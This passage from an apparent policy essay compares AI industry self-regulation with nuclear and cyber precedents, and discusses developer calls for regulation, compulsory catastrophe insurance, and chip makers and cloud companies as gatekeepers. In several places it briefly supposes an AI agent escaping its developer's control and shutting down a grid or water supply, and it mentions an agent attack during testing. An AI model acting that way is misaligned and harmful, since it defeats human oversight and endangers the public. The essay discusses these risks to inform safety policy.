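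Regulators elsewhere are closer to acting. The European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If Australia carries out its plan, developers will face a second regulator with real powers. But a government outside the United States can at most shut an American developer out of one market, whereas the NRC could close a utility's only nuclear plant.

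AI companies' attitude to regulation is the largest difference from the cyber cases. Business groups campaigned against the 2012 cybersecurity bill, and pipeline operators won looser rules within a year of the Colonial attack. On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a dangerous model. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

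Some of this may be self-interest, as Sacks suspects, because a leading company has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone. But Anthropic has also slowed its own work in ways its rivals have not. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is testing a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. He describes these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that both companies pointed to their decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards.

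### What kind of disaster might be enough

The 2026 record weakens the claim that an industry acts only after a shock. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind: the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI was speeding up its own development. Both reasons reflect fears about the future. AI researchers have warned of disasters for years, which has prepared companies to read a small incident as a sign of a larger one. Few people outside the field saw SolarWinds as a sign of something larger, and the nuclear industry was not in the habit of reading incidents this way before 1979.

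The record does not yet show that fear alone can produce an institute with inspections and penalties. Even after Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, the chemical industry's response included neither. Amodei is unusually willing to be inspected, but an institute would also need the consent of the least willing large developer.

Some AI disasters would be more likely than others to bring developers together. Bhardwaj's examples are an AI that shuts down an electricity grid or a town's water, and mass misdiagnosis in a health system. A blackout would be sudden and visible, and people could trace it to one developer's agent. Misdiagnosis would harm patients one at a time over months, in many hospitals, and doctors might put each case down to ordinary error. It could do more harm than the blackout but be less likely to bring developers together. The argument from the cyber record is therefore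 strongest for harms such as fraud, bad medical advice and small intrusions, and weaker for an agent that escapes its developer's control and breaks something everyone uses.

An industry also has to survive a disaster to build a safety institute in response. The nuclear industry survived Three Mile Island, but no one can ensure that the first serious AI accident will be as mild. Kierans and colleagues think the damage from an AI system that escapes human control could exceed what any industry could pay for. AI developers who wait for a disaster may face one worse than Three Mile Island, which is a better reason to act early than any forecast of whether a disaster will happen.

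### Insurance as a substitute for a disaster

Trout examines whether insurers could make AI developers more careful. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. All insurance faces the problem of moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers can counter it by making customers bear part of the loss, monitoring them, charging careless ones more, or refusing to cover them. They can also fund safety research. If these efforts improve safety more than moral hazard reduces it, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect.

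Insurance is most likely to make companies safer when they otherwise have poor incentives. One cause of poor incentives is that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a risk of one in a thousand each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. If the law made the company insure against the full amount, a fair premium would be about $500 million a year, and it would fall as the company became safer. In practice no insurer could cover $500 billion, so compulsory insurance would close only part of the gap.

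The example also shows why developers would not buy such insurance voluntarily. They would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

Trout finds other poor incentives in the AI industry. Developers race for market share, safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout argues that insurance adds more when an accident hurts outsiders rather than customers, because customers can take their business elsewhere. Hugging Face and the Australian health service were both outsiders.

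The market would not create the right kind of insurer without help, so Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A broad requirement to insure against everyday losses would be worse. A single specialized insurer would cover all of these developers, ideally a mutual that they own together. Trout would bar captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, presumably because a captive has little reason to be stricter than its owner.

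A mutual insurer for AI developers would be close to what the nuclear industry has in NEIL and American Nuclear Insurers. It could also supply the shared fate that AI developers partly lack. If each developer had to help pay for the others' accidents, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act, each would want to know how carefully the others worked, even before a disaster happened.

Critics doubt that insurers usually do this job well. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's 2022 article *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* for examples of insurers that failed to limit moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Cyber insurers have shown some of the same faults, since they often assess customers by questionnaire. A monopoly insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it might be lenient with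 its members if they ran it, and with only five or six members it could not spread a large loss very far.

Trout also answers objections that the risk is impossible to price, that insurers would lobby for their own interests, and that compulsory insurance would displace ordinary regulation. Nuclear insurers did price a new risk, but they later had INPO's grades to help, and an AI insurer would need an equally good inspector. The auditors that developers are due to hire by the end of 2026 could fill this role if the insurer could see their reports and developers could not freely choose their auditors.

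The larger difficulty is political. Compulsory insurance needs an act of Congress, as federal reinsurance for cyberattacks did. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act could persuade developers to accept stricter standards, although they note that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Amodei has argued that regulation should not release AI companies from civil liability. Congress might find a cap hard to defend if it left victims of an AI disaster without full compensation.

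### Chip makers and cloud companies as gatekeepers

Chip makers and cloud companies could in principle be gatekeepers for AI, as browser makers and card networks are in cybersecurity. Frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and many rent them from cloud companies. Either kind of supplier could refuse to serve a developer that failed an audit.

Hatz found that many writers already want to control AI through chips, as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Most of these proposals would give governments that control. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home and restrict supplies to non-participants. National security also gives governments a motive that private suppliers lack, since Amodei and others want to keep advanced chips and remote access to data centres from China.

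Private suppliers have weaker reasons to act. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips, signed the White House accord, and a backlash against AI would badly hurt its business. But it earns money on every sale, like the card networks that are lenient with merchants, and it cannot easily take back a chip it has sold. Cloud companies can cut off a customer's access at any time. The largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop their own AI models and have invested in other developers. A cloud company that cut off a frontier developer could lose one of its biggest customers and would be accused of disabling a competitor.

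Cloud companies could act earlier than browser makers, who see a certificate only after an authority has issued it. They supply the computers on which developers train and test their models. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any customer had used the agents involved, and Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them. A gatekeeper that controlled only the sale of finished products, such as an app store, would act too late. But cloud companies usually promise not to look at what their customers are doing, so they would have to rely on an auditor's report, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. They would also probably find it easier to cut off a small developer than a large one, and the large developers build the most powerful models.
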